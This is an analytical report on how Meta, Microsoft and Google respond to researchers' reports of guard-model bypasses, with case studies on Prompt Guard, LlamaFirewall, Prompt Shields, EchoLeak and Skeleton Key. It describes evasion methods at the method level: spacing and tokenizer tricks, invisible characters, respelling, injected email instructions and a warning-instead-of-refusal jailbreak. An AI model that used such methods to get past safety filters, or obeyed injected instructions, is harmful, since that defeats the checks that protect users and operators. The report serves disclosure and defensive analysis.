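# How vendors respond when outside researchers report guard model bypasses

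## Guard models and the conventions of vulnerability disclosure

A guard model is a classifier that labels the text going into or coming out of a language model as safe or unsafe, so that an application can block unsafe text. Companies that build chatbots, email assistants and other agents on large language models (LLMs) add guard models because an LLM's own safety training does not stop every abuse. Meta, Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and a number of startups make them. Some vendors supply only the classifier, while others sell a guardrail, which is the whole product or service that filters an LLM's traffic, usually with one or more guard models inside. Outside researchers look for inputs that get past guard models and report them to the makers, much as they report flaws in ordinary software. The long-standing conventions for handling reports of software flaws only partly fit guard models.

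### What a guard model does and where it sits

Most of the reports concern two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its safety rules forbid, and the attacker is normally the user who types it. A prompt injection is text that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not intend, and it often arrives inside material that somebody else wrote. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant. The user asks for a summary of a long message, and the sender has put commands near the bottom. The model receives the developer's request and the sender's commands as one stretch of text and cannot tell them apart.

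Meta's Prompt Guard, from July 2024, illustrates how guard models work. According to Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the classifier labels a passage of up to 512 tokens (word fragments) as benign, injection or jailbreak. Developers split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel. They also set the score at which the application treats a text as an attack. The model is small enough to run before every LLM call without special hardware.

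Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says that Model Armor inspects the user's prompt before it, or a cleaned version of it, goes to the LLM, and inspects the LLM's response before the user receives it. Model Armor returns a verdict, and the application or gateway that called it does the blocking. In "inspect only" mode, Model Armor logs the violation and lets the traffic through. Microsoft's Prompt Shields returns separate values for whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the request. An attack that succeeds against a finished application therefore does not prove that the guard model missed it, because the guard may have flagged the text while the customer's settings allowed it to pass.

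A bypass is an input that a guard model should flag but does not, and that the protected large language model (LLM) still understands. An attacker can easily scramble a malicious prompt until a classifier no longer recognises it, but this does not help if the LLM cannot understand it either. Meta considers this an advantage of Prompt Guard, because an attack has to get past both the guard and the LLM behind it. Attackers exploit the difference in ability between the two models. Prompt Guard's backbone has 86 million parameters, while the LLMs it protects commonly have billions, and a large model can often recover the meaning of altered text that a small one misreads. A useful bypass report therefore needs to include the attack success rate, which is the share of altered malicious inputs that the guard labels harmless, and some evidence that an LLM still acted on them.

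### Open-weight guards and hosted guards

Prompt Guard is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and Meta cannot update the copies already in use. After a report, Meta can train a better version, publish it and ask people to switch. In April 2025 it released Llama Prompt Guard 2. Meta's developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, presents the model as a drop-in replacement to which developers "should migrate".

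The old version also remains available. In September 2026, the entry for Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed 4,494,080 downloads without stating a period. In June 2026, the page for its larger successor, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, showed 147,935 downloads for the preceding month. The two counts may cover different periods, and a download is not a deployed product, so they can't be used to compare numbers of users. Even so, the first version is probably still in use.

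Prompt Shields and Model Armor are hosted on their vendors' servers, so each vendor can change its product for all customers at once, though Google in practice moves in stages. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Google introduced numbered filter versions in May 2026, and version 3 contained a retrained filter for injections and jailbreaks. On September 18, nearly four months after the new filter's release, Google made version 3 the "Stable" one in most regions, and customers whose settings follow that label moved to it automatically. Customers who had fixed their settings to version 1 or 2 had to migrate by December 17, 2026, the retirement date in most regions.

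Microsoft publishes less about its changes. *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* promises that new defences are "regularly added" as new attack types come to light, but doesn't list them. Donoher (2025), a customer using a related Microsoft filter for self-harm content, reported in *Updates to content filtering?* that a prompt the filter had blocked about 60% of the time in July was passing consistently in August, although he had changed nothing. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum, who does not speak for the company, replied that these filters have no public changelog.

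Anyone can rerun an old bypass against the exact Prompt Guard file that a researcher tested, but nobody outside Microsoft can do the same with last year's Prompt Shields. If a bypass stops working on Prompt Shields, the researcher usually cannot tell whether the report or a routine update caused the change. Meta acknowledges that Prompt Guard's openness also helps attackers, who can study the model at length and build inputs to mislead it.

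### The usual course of a vulnerability report

In coordinated disclosure a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor and the two agree when to publish, so that a fix can come first. CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled such cases since 1988, describes the process in a public guide. In ordinary software a report that goes well passes through these steps:

1. Private report. The researcher sends the vendor a technical description, or goes through a coordinator such as CERT/CC if necessary.
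2. Acknowledgement. The vendor confirms that it has received the report.
3. Reproduction. An analyst repeats the fault to make sure that the report is accurate.
4. Severity rating. The vendor judges how much harm the flaw could do and ranks it against other reports.
5. Fix. Engineers develop and test a patch, or some other remedy if a patch is not possible.
6. CVE number. The flaw receives a public identifier, which vendors and users can use to track it.
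7. Advisory. The vendor tells its customers which versions have the flaw and what to do about it.
8. Publication. The embargo, the period since the private report, ends and the technical details come out.

The order varies slightly between cases. CERT/CC's adaptation of ISO/IEC 30111, an international standard for vulnerability handling, adds a final phase called deployment, in which the fix reaches the systems people run. Deployment can follow the fix almost at once for a hosted guard, but for an open-weight guard it depends on thousands of developers whom the vendor may not know.

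Some researchers reject the embargo and publish everything without waiting for a fix, which is called full disclosure. Others sell their findings. Bug bounty programmes pay for valid reports, and TechTarget's *What is a vulnerability disclosure and why is it important?* treats them as a regular part of vulnerability management, alongside code audits and penetration tests. Vendors that pay for reports have to decide which ones are valid, and they close many as informative, meaning that they find the information useful but do not consider it a vulnerability to pay for or track.

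Safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. It matters more for hosted guards, because testing one means sending attacks to somebody else's servers, whereas a researcher can test Prompt Guard on a laptop.

### The 90-day deadline

The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software. Each of its reports has carried a notice, quoted in Google Project Zero (2019), that the bug is subject to a 90-day disclosure deadline. The pressure seems to have worked. Security Magazine reported that, around the start of 2020, the team said vendors had met the deadline for 97.7% of its reports.

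From 2021, under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, vendors had 90 days to produce a patch. If a vendor met the deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. For example, a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. If no patch arrived, the team published on day 90, with a possible grace period for a vendor that was about to finish. In July 2025, the team also began disclosing that a report existed within about a week of filing it (Willis, 2025).

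That arrangement ended in November 2026. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. The team says LLMs help attackers find the same bugs sooner and turn a patch into a working attack almost immediately. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins is unpersuaded and warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that overloaded software maintainers will burn out and give up.

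The 90-day disclosure deadline was never universal. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, generally allowed 120 days and introduced shorter periods for failed patches in 2022, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open-ended by default for bugs the company finds in other people's software. Anthropic, by contrast, will shorten its deadlines from January 1, 2027, giving vendors 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change does not generally cover bugs that outsiders report to Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

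People who find bugs set their own disclosure deadlines, so someone who reports a guard model bypass can choose 90 days, another period or no deadline. A deadline for a fix also assumes that the vendor can finish the fix and know that it is finished.

### Vulnerability or expected miss

That assumption is reasonable for most software bugs. If a program fails to check the length of an input, a developer can add the check and rerun the input to confirm the fix. But a classifier has no single faulty line to correct, and it makes some errors however well its makers train it.

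Meta published error rates for the first Prompt Guard. On test data from the same sources as its training data, the model caught 99.9% of jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 0.4% of harmless texts. It caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a separate source, with 3.9% false alarms, and 91.5% of machine-translated versions. It caught 71.4% of a set of difficult hidden instructions from an existing benchmark, which were not written to evade Prompt Guard in particular.

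Part of a guard model's error depends on settings the customer chooses. Google lets Model Armor customers flag only content with a high likelihood of violation, or medium and above, or low and above. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Google suggests starting at medium for injections and jailbreaks, but at high for applications such as Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant. The same input could therefore pass under one customer's settings and be flagged under another's, and when it passes, it is not obvious that the vendor has a flaw to fix.

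A vendor can therefore reasonably argue that a bypass is an expected miss, because its published error rate already allows for some missed attacks. Meta stated in advance that Prompt Guard "is not immune to adaptive attacks". Google directs customers to Cloud Customer Care, its support desk, for help with missed attacks, and Microsoft's troubleshooting advice for attacks that Prompt Shields misses begins with the customer's own configuration.

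This argument is weak because an error rate is an average over a fixed test set, while an attacker chooses the input. Suppose each variant of a malicious prompt had an independent 2.5% chance of getting past the guard, the miss rate on Meta's separate jailbreak set. An attacker who tried 28 variants would have a slightly better than even chance that at least one would succeed. Real variants are not independent, and the LLM may still refuse, but a guard with that miss rate gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. The case for calling a bypass a vulnerability is stronger still when a single method of altering text works on nearly any malicious prompt, because the method is repeatable, like a software bug, and the vendor can test whether it still works after a change. One misclassified prompt is much harder to describe as a flaw, and many reports fall somewhere between the two.

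The guard's role in the system also matters. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta present the company's open-source guardrail in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) as a "final layer of defense", needed because no deterministic solution exists. Bypasses are to be expected for the same reason, even though a bypass of the final layer sounds serious.

Retraining a guard model is a less definitive fix than patching software. A retrained model may catch the reported examples but miss similar ones, or it may catch both but start blocking harmless text. Vendors' written policies differ on which bypasses are in scope, and some programmes had yet to decide in 2026. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, urged programmes that accept AI-related reports to decide whether universal jailbreaks are in scope, and who assesses them, before reports arrived in large numbers.

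### How a vendor can respond

A report of a bypass can meet with seven responses, and one report may draw several of them.

| Response | What the vendor does |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Confirms receipt, or agrees that the bypass works |
| Rated | Assigns a severity, which may be low |
| Mitigated | Changes something around the guard model, such as how the product cleans up text beforehand, or advises customers to change their settings |
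| Retrained | Trains the same guard on new data and updates the product |
| Replaced | Issues a successor that users may have to adopt themselves |
| Closed without action | Declines to change anything, for instance by closing the report as informative |
| Unanswered | Gives no known reply |

A vendor's reply to a report does not always show whether the vendor fixed the bypass. A vendor may thank the researcher, agree that the bypass works and leave the product unchanged. The operator of a hosted service may also retrain its filter a month later without ever replying, and the researcher's account will then record only that the operator did not respond. An unanswered report is therefore weak evidence that the bypass still works, and only a new test of the current product can show whether it does.

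## Case reports: Meta's Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall

Meta released Prompt Guard on July 23, 2024, and outside researchers bypassed it within a week. By June 2025, researchers at four companies had reported or published bypasses of Prompt Guard, its successor, or LlamaFirewall, the guardrail Meta built around that successor. Most of the evidence about Meta's replies comes from the researchers who reported the bypasses, or from journalists who relied on them.

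### Robust Intelligence and the first model

Robust Intelligence, an AI security company now owned by Cisco, audited Prompt Guard in the first week after the guard's release. Its researchers compared Prompt Guard with the Microsoft model that Meta had trained further to make it, looked for parts that the training had barely changed, and found a bypass that needed only changes to a prompt's spacing and punctuation. The company's *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024) reports a test on 450 harmful prompts from the public benchmark Sorry-Bench. Prompt Guard flagged all 450 in their original form but only one after the change, an attack success rate of 99.8%.

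That figure covers only the guard. The researchers also tried some altered text on ChatGPT and Claude to see whether an LLM could still read it. Both models understood the text but refused to comply, according to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*. The LLMs' own safety training stopped the attack in this trial, but a model with weaker safety training might have complied.

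The perfect score on the unaltered prompts is also less impressive than it looks. SC Media divides the 450 prompts into 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks, probably using Prompt Guard's own labels. Meta advised developers to act only on the jailbreak label when screening users' messages, because users need some freedom in phrasing, and to act on both labels when screening third-party text. If the labels were the guard's own, a chatbot that followed this advice would have let most of the 450 prompts through unaltered. The bypass mattered more for applications that screen web pages or emails, where both labels apply.

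In the week before the blog post, according to SC Media, Robust Intelligence told Meta about the bypass, suggested countermeasures and opened a public issue in the GitHub repository for Meta's Llama models. The post came out on Monday, July 29, with working code. There was effectively no embargo, because anyone could read the GitHub issue. Meta had partly invited this by directing people, in the terms attached to Prompt Guard, to that same public page for issues with the model and to a separate address for "bugs and security concerns". A researcher who finds that a guard misses attacks could reasonably choose either.

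In the original post, Robust Intelligence wrote that Meta had acknowledged the issue and was "actively working on a fix". The post later appeared on Cisco's site, almost unchanged except for the statement that Meta had "fixed it". Neither version dates or describes the fix, and it is unclear how the GitHub issue ended.

Cisco could mean several things by "fixed." Meta might have replaced the model file with a retrained one. There is little sign of this, and the first model's Hugging Face entry still includes a checksum file stamped July 15, 2024, a week before the release. That is weak evidence, since an old checksum file can survive a change of model. Meta might instead have changed its published helper code for running Prompt Guard so that it cleans up text before the guard reads it. That would protect only developers who use that code. Or Cisco might mean Prompt Guard 2, which arrived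 nine months after the report. Each of these would partly justify the word "fixed," but only replacing the model file would have repaired the model that Robust Intelligence tested, and only for people who downloaded it again.

### Mindgard's report of March 2025

Mindgard, another company that sells AI security testing, sent Meta the next report on the same model on March 11, 2025, and published its findings two days later. Its short advisory, *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025), claims that an attacker can "fully evade, or greatly degrade" the classifier, and its timeline contains no reply from Meta. In April, *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025), a paper on Prompt Guard and five other protection systems, reported evasion rates of up to 100%.

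Two days is very short compared with the 90 that vendors of ordinary software commonly have. Meta could not have retrained and tested a classifier in that time, and it may not have finished reading the report. The missing reply in the advisory is therefore weak evidence of how Meta treats reports, since Meta could have answered on March 14 and the advisory would look the same unless Mindgard updated it.

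Mindgard had some reason to publish quickly. An embargo protects the customers of a hosted service, but for an open-weight model it mostly gives the vendor time to prepare a successor or write a warning. A simple bypass of this model had also been public since the previous July. Still, waiting a few weeks would have done Mindgard little harm and would have allowed Meta to tell developers what to change, such as how to clean text before it reaches the guard. It would also have produced a more useful record of what Meta was willing to do.

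### Prompt Guard 2 and the 2024 weakness

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 at its LlamaCon event, seven weeks after Mindgard's report. The model card is the closest thing to a public answer to Robust Intelligence. Among the changes, Meta lists a refined way of splitting text into tokens, meant to resist "whitespace manipulations and fragmented tokens", which is the weakness Robust Intelligence had described.

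An outside reading of the files supports the claim. Adam Chester of SpecterOps, a company that carries out simulated attacks for clients, examined the new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) shows that it removes all spaces before splitting the text. The guard should therefore give a prompt the same label however an attacker spaces it, so the spacing trick central to the 2024 bypass should no longer work. The fix is sensible and fairly general, because Meta did not rely only on adding the reported examples to the training data.

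Meta does not credit Robust Intelligence, Mindgard or any other outside reporter in the card. The card says the training data include results from "red-teaming earlier versions of Prompt Guard", which means attacking them to find weaknesses. That might cover outside reports, but the first model's card contains nearly the same sentence, so it is weak evidence that outsiders' work contributed to the second. The match between the reported weakness and the new tokenizer is much better evidence that it did. The 2024 report, or the publicity around it, seems likely to have influenced the design. Mindgard's report probably came too late to matter much.

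Meta also made changes in Prompt Guard 2 that were unrelated to spacing, including a new training objective meant to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. It tested both models on a private benchmark. At a threshold where 1% of harmless English texts raised a false alarm, the first model caught 21.2% of attacks and the larger version of the second caught 97.5%. On AgentDojo, a set of tests in which an LLM agent works with tools while attackers try to redirect it, the first model prevented 67.6% of attacks and the second 81.2%, at a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%.

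The 21.2% is far below the first model's results on the 2024 card, though the test sets differ and most of the older results allowed more false alarms. A developer who read only the 2024 card would have had no reason to expect the guard to miss nearly four in five attacks when fewer false alarms were allowed. Meta's own numbers therefore support moving away from the first model, regardless of any reported bypass.

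Meta also narrowed what the guard is supposed to catch. Prompt Guard 2 labels text either benign or malicious, and text counts as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, however harmful it is otherwise. Meta dropped the separate injection label because it had found the goal of detecting injections "too broad to be useful". The narrower definition makes Robust Intelligence's experiment hard to repeat on the new model, because many harmful requests do not try to override anything, and Prompt Guard 2 should label those benign even before they are altered. A fair retest needs to use prompts that both models should flag and compare each model's results before and after the alteration.

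### Trendyol and LlamaFirewall

Meta released LlamaFirewall together with Prompt Guard 2. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, it combines the new guard with AlignmentCheck, which looks for signs that an agent's goal has been hijacked, and CodeShield, which looks for insecure code. Trendyol, a large Turkish online retailer, tested LlamaFirewall because it wanted to use LLMs in its internal developer tools. Unlike most of those who reported bypasses, Trendyol was a prospective user of the guardrail and had no competing security product to advertise.

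Two second-hand accounts describe what Trendyol found. One is a trade news article, Cyber Security News' *Meta’s Llama Firewall Bypassed Using Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, and the other is a student's blog post, Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025). Both report that Trendyol tried 100 malicious inputs and that about half got through. The successful ones included instructions in Turkish, respelled words and text hidden in invisible characters. CodeShield also passed generated code with a well-known database vulnerability, a different kind of failure because nobody had disguised the code.

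Only Cyber Security News covers Meta's response to Trendyol. On May 5, 2025, days after LlamaFirewall's release, Trendyol reported that multilingual and respelled inputs could bypass it. Meta acknowledged the report and began an internal review. On June 3 it closed the report as informative and paid no bounty. Cyber Security News does not give Meta's reasons, and Meta does not appear to have commented publicly. Google closed a related report from Trendyol as a duplicate.

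Meta could have defended the decision by citing its own documentation. It had evaluated Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages, not including Turkish. It had also described the model as a detector of "explicit, known attack patterns" and warned that attackers might design inputs to evade it. A miss on a Turkish sentence is consistent with those limits. The guard is a trained classifier built on a multilingual model, so Cyber Security News describes it poorly when it attributes the misses to a rule set of English keywords and exact matches. Meta had no list of forbidden words to which it could add Turkish ones.

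The 50% figure is also hard to interpret because neither account explains how Trendyol chose the 100 inputs, how many used each technique or what threshold it set. Half getting through would be unsurprising if the team kept the variants that seemed promising, but very bad if it drew them from ordinary attack collections. Neither account mentions AlignmentCheck, so the tests may not have covered all of LlamaFirewall. It is also unclear how many of the roughly 50 successful inputs an LLM then followed, although Cyber Security News describes a model carrying out one hidden instruction.

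Even so, closing the report as informative seems a weak response to some of what Trendyol found. Respelling is an old trick that works in any language, and few prompts need invisible characters. A program can strip many of those characters out before the guard runs, and Meta could at least have recommended that. Perhaps Meta passed the findings to the team that trains the guard, which would be compatible with the "informative" label. But neither Trendyol nor the developers who had just installed LlamaFirewall had any way of knowing.

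### SpecterOps and the new tokenizer

SpecterOps published Chester's post about Prompt Guard 2 on the day Meta closed Trendyol's report. The post contains no disclosure timeline and no mention of contacting Meta. Chester writes that he downloaded the new model before a flight, got past it almost at once, and nearly posted a joke about it on Twitter before deciding to look into the cause. Meta may well have learned of the bypass from the post, though Chester may have told the company and left that out. No reply from Meta is on record, possibly because nobody sent it a report.

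Chester's first bypass worked on Prompt Guard 2, and he tried it on OpenAI's o3, a far larger model that could reconstruct the damaged words. But he thought developers would mostly put the guard in front of smaller models that they run themselves, and a small model might be as confused by the altered text as the guard was. So he looked for prompts that the guard would misread and an ordinary open-weight LLM would not.

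Chester found them by exploiting the guard's tokenizer, which removes spaces and then has to infer where words begin and end. He found wordings that the tokenizer splits in the wrong places but that the LLM behind the guard, which keeps the spaces, reads correctly. The guard rated one such prompt as safe with 99% confidence. A model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, interpreted another correctly and produced reasoning in favor of following the new instruction.

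The change that closed the 2024 bypass seems to have helped open this one. Chester did not run his prompts on the first model, so his post cannot show how much of the weakness is new. He worked from a handful of examples and did not report an attack success rate. He also said he had no formula for prompts that would always fool the guard and still work on the LLM. His post is good evidence that the weakness exists, but much weaker evidence of how often an attacker could exploit it. Trendyol's results support him on one point, since both found, within about a month of each other, that small spelling changes could get past Prompt Guard 2.

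### What happens to the old model

Replacing Prompt Guard let Meta change the tokenizer, the training objective and the labels together, which a patch could not have done. By Meta's own measurements, the new model is much better. But developers who wanted an improved model from Meta had to wait nine months, with working attack code public throughout, and only those who switched to the new model benefited.

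Many users apparently have not switched to Prompt Guard 2. In early June 2026, more than a year after its release, the Hugging Face page for the first model showed 897,744 downloads over the preceding month, about six times the figure on Meta's page for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. These two figures have the same label and come from the same month, so they can be compared with each other, but not with the September count for the first model. Counting downloads of the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model may narrow the gap somewhat.

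An automated system that downloads the files every time it starts can add hundreds to the count, which also leaves out any company that downloaded Prompt Guard once in 2024 and still runs it. A few such systems could therefore account for much of the difference, though few people would download a superseded model that often out of curiosity.

One reason may be that people who download the first model from Hugging Face are not told to migrate. Meta gives that advice on its own documentation site, but in June 2026 the Hugging Face model card had no notice of a successor. It still presented the 2024 test results and recommended the model as a useful starting point. Meta's entry for the model records an edit on November 12, 2025, half a year after Prompt Guard 2 came out, so someone was still maintaining it. Microsoft's catalogue of AI models also still listed the first version in June 2026,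 with Meta's description. By contrast, Mozilla.ai's library, which lets developers use many guardrails through one interface, lists only the two newer models as supported on its *prompt guard* page.

Switching to Prompt Guard 2 also takes more work than Meta suggests. Meta calls it a drop-in replacement "for all use cases", but notes a few paragraphs later that it lacks the injection label. A developer who had followed the original advice and used that label to screen web pages or emails would have to redesign the filter or accept that it now checks for a narrower range of attacks. The developer would also have to set new score thresholds, and the new model has a different licence. None of this is difficult, but a team that has never heard of the bypass has little reason to switch.

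On the Prompt Guard 2 card, Meta invites people to report vulnerabilities and promises to "look to incorporate improvements into future versions". This policy is reasonable for an open-weight model, and it may explain why Meta could close Trendyol's report without changing anything at the time. But it depends on Meta releasing a new version. In August 2026, fifteen months after that report, Meta's documentation still presented Prompt Guard 2 as the new, updated model, so developers had not yet received a new Prompt Guard that used anything Meta learned from Trendyol or Chester.

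Meta could reasonably leave the old files in place, because removing them would break products that fetch them automatically and prevent researchers from checking the 2024 results. Adding a sentence to the top of the old model card, with links to the successor and the known bypasses, would avoid both problems.

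## Case reports: Microsoft's and Google's hosted services

Outsiders can rarely find out what Microsoft or Google changed in a hosted guard after a report. The fullest public record covers two reports that Mindgard sent Microsoft in 2024, and nearly all of it comes from Mindgard.

### Mindgard's two reports to Microsoft

Both reports concerned Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service. One was about AI Text Moderation, a filter that scores text for hate speech, sexual material and other harmful content, and the other was about Prompt Shields. Customers who deployed an OpenAI model on Azure got the text filter automatically but had to switch on Prompt Shields themselves, according to Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*.

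Mindgard placed Prompt Shields and the text filter in front of ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo and made small changes to the characters or words of harmful text. Prompt Shields caught 89% of a set of unaltered jailbreaks. Four of the five kinds of character change cut that detection rate by 78% to 100%, while the fifth raised it slightly. Changing whole words cut it by at most 13%. The text filter did worse against both types of change, losing at least 83% of its detection to character changes and up to 58% to word changes.

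Mindgard counted a changed label as a success and did not report how often ChatGPT understood the altered text and complied with it. It gave the text filter's starting accuracy as 90% on 1,000 forum posts, 891 of which were harmless. A filter that flagged nothing would have classified 89% of those posts correctly, so Mindgard presumably meant the share of hateful posts caught. According to the company's press release, as it appears in SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft’s Azure AI system filters*, the text filter's detection fell to 19.37%. The blog post's figures imply exactly that number for Prompt Shields, so someone probably attached it to the wrong filter. The drops are still far too large for such errors to matter much.

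Mindgard first noticed the problem on February 20, 2024. It filed the text moderation report through Microsoft's portal for researchers on March 4, and Microsoft acknowledged the report and the issue on March 7. Mindgard filed the Prompt Shields report on June 6. The disclosure closed on June 18, with Microsoft rating the severity as moderate and promising fixes in upcoming updates. The two reports had separate case numbers, but Mindgard records only one closing and one rating. It is unclear whether Microsoft rated them separately, or how closely it had looked at the Prompt Shields report in the twelve days since it arrived.

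A moderate rating is defensible for what Mindgard showed. Microsoft currently reserves its highest ratings for attacks that expose other users' data or act on their behalf, and fooling a filter alone does neither.

### Conflicting dates

Mindgard's pages give conflicting dates for several of these events. According to the opening of the blog post, Mindgard discovered and disclosed both flaws in February 2024, but the post's timeline puts the reports in March and June. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) also date the first disclosures to February in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Mindgard's study with Lancaster University of six guardrails, including Prompt Guard. The press release dates Microsoft's acknowledgement of the results to June, three months later than the timeline does. Perhaps Microsoft confirmed receipt in March and agreed on how serious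 the problem was in June, and the press release mentions only the latter.

The sources also differ on when the flaws became public. The blog post gives June 18, as does Mindgard's *Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety Guardrail Evasion* (2024), the advisory on the text filter. Mindgard's *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024) gives June 24. Hackread's *Azure AI Vulnerabilities Allowed Bypass of Moderation Safeguards* reports that Mindgard shared the details only after Microsoft had strengthened its defences in October.

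These accounts fit together if Mindgard published two short advisories in June and the full write-up in the autumn. The advisories make the same broad claim as Mindgard's later one on Prompt Guard, and they name no technique. If so, Mindgard warned the public early but held back the useful details until Microsoft had had several months to act. That seems a good way to disclose a bypass of a hosted guard. Mindgard gave Microsoft far more time than it later gave Meta.

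The order of events is reasonably clear, but the dates differ between pages, so Microsoft's speed is hard to measure. Microsoft acknowledged the problem after three days according to one page and after three months according to another.

### What Microsoft changed

Mindgard says that by October 2024 Microsoft had "deployed stronger mitigations to reduce the impact of this vulnerability", but gives no results from a new test. The press release attributes the improvement to "outright fixes or improvements in detection", which suggests that Mindgard did not know what Microsoft had done. Microsoft may have retrained the classifiers, cleaned up text before passing it to them, or both.

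Microsoft's public documents do not settle the matter. The service's release notes, *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*, list new features and retired versions, but the entries up to October 2024 include nothing about the bypasses or a fix. The version numbers in the notes are for the programming interface, and the volunteer moderator who answered Donoher in 2025 said that Microsoft can tune the classifiers without changing them. Customers therefore could not use a version number to tell the filter Mindgard had bypassed from its replacement. Microsoft also does not appear to have sent them an advisory.

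Prompt Shields was still in preview when Mindgard reported the weakness. Microsoft made it generally available in August 2024, two months after promising fixes. The announcement described it as "a robust AI security feature" and did not mention any reported weakness. The improved classifier may have shipped with that release, in which case customers who waited for general availability never used the weak one. If it came later, Microsoft released the product with a flaw it already knew about. Customers couldn't tell which had happened, and those who had read Mindgard's June advisory would have had good reason to ask.

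The moderate rating also affected what Microsoft had to publish. On June 27, nine days after Mindgard's case closed, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that cloud providers had until then usually not disclosed flaws they could fix themselves. The new policy was an improvement, but it covered only critical flaws, so a moderate one could still go without a public record. The text moderation report eventually received a public identifier, AVID-2026-R0435, from AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities that Microsoft does not run. The entry repeats Mindgard's summary and lists no fix.

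The clearest change Microsoft has announced to Prompt Shields since then is Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the system can distinguish it from trusted text. Microsoft presented it at its Build conference in 2025 as a defence against instructions hidden in documents and emails. It is unlikely to be the fix Mindgard was promised, because it addresses a different problem from altered characters and Microsoft had already linked to its research paper on Spotlighting in the August 2024 announcement.

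Mindgard and Microsoft seem to have been on good terms. Mindgard thanked Microsoft for its help, and Hackett and colleagues say that all the parties they contacted agreed to publication of the 2025 paper, which reported that Prompt Shields could still be evaded. Those parties should include Meta, so Meta probably did answer Mindgard at some point, although Mindgard's advisory on Prompt Guard records no reply.

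By August 2026 Microsoft had renamed Azure AI Content Safety to Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane. A new customer who searches for the current name may not find the 2024 reports.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft disclosed much more about a case in which bypassing its classifier was only the first step. In January 2025, Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, privately reported a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's Office applications. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case in *EchoLeak*, largely from Aim Labs' account. An email worded like ordinary business correspondence got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, and flaws in how Copilot handled links and images then let data leak without the victim clicking anything.

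Microsoft had started fixing the flaw by April and deployed a fix on its servers in May. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, the same day as the advisory. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the flaw had a critical rating and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft thanked Aim Labs, told customers they did not need to do anything, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

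Both Mindgard and Aim Labs got text past a Microsoft classifier. The main difference is that Aim Labs also showed what an attacker could steal that way. This demonstration seems to have led to the critical rating, the CVE number and the public thanks, but it is less clear that it led to a faster fix. Aim Labs waited about four months. Mindgard reported its Prompt Shields findings in June 2024, and the stronger mitigations were in place by October, so that repair took about the same time or less. The comparison is rough because Aim Labs' attack involved several components and Microsoft had to deal with more than a classifier.

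It is also unclear whether Microsoft changed the classifier. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft began removing certain links and embedded images from incoming content, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Neither change would help the classifier recognise a carefully worded email. Closing the routes by which data could leave was probably the right priority, since it works even when the classifier misses the attack. But an attacker who finds another route might be able to reuse much the same wording.

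Even the CVE record told customers little about which versions of Copilot were affected. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, which includes an update from November 2026, gives the affected version only as a dash, which makes some sense for a service with one current version at a time.

### Skeleton Key

In 2024 Microsoft disclosed a jailbreak that its researchers had found in other companies' models. The technique, which they called Skeleton Key, gets a model to attach a warning to forbidden content instead of refusing to produce it. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* reports that it worked in April and May 2024 on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere, but mostly failed on GPT-4.

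Microsoft told the affected companies before it published the full account, so that they could decide on their own mitigations. It had already briefly mentioned the technique under another name in a talk at Build. Microsoft does not say how much notice it gave the companies, what they replied or which of them changed anything.

Skeleton Key attacks the LLM itself, and Microsoft used its guard, Prompt Shields, as part of the remedy. It set Prompt Shields to detect and block the technique for the models it manages on Azure, and it updated the LLM software behind Copilot. It advised customers to filter both inputs and outputs, write clearer instructions for the model and watch for repeated abuse. It also recommended the most restrictive threshold for Prompt Shields, without mentioning that this would block more harmless text.

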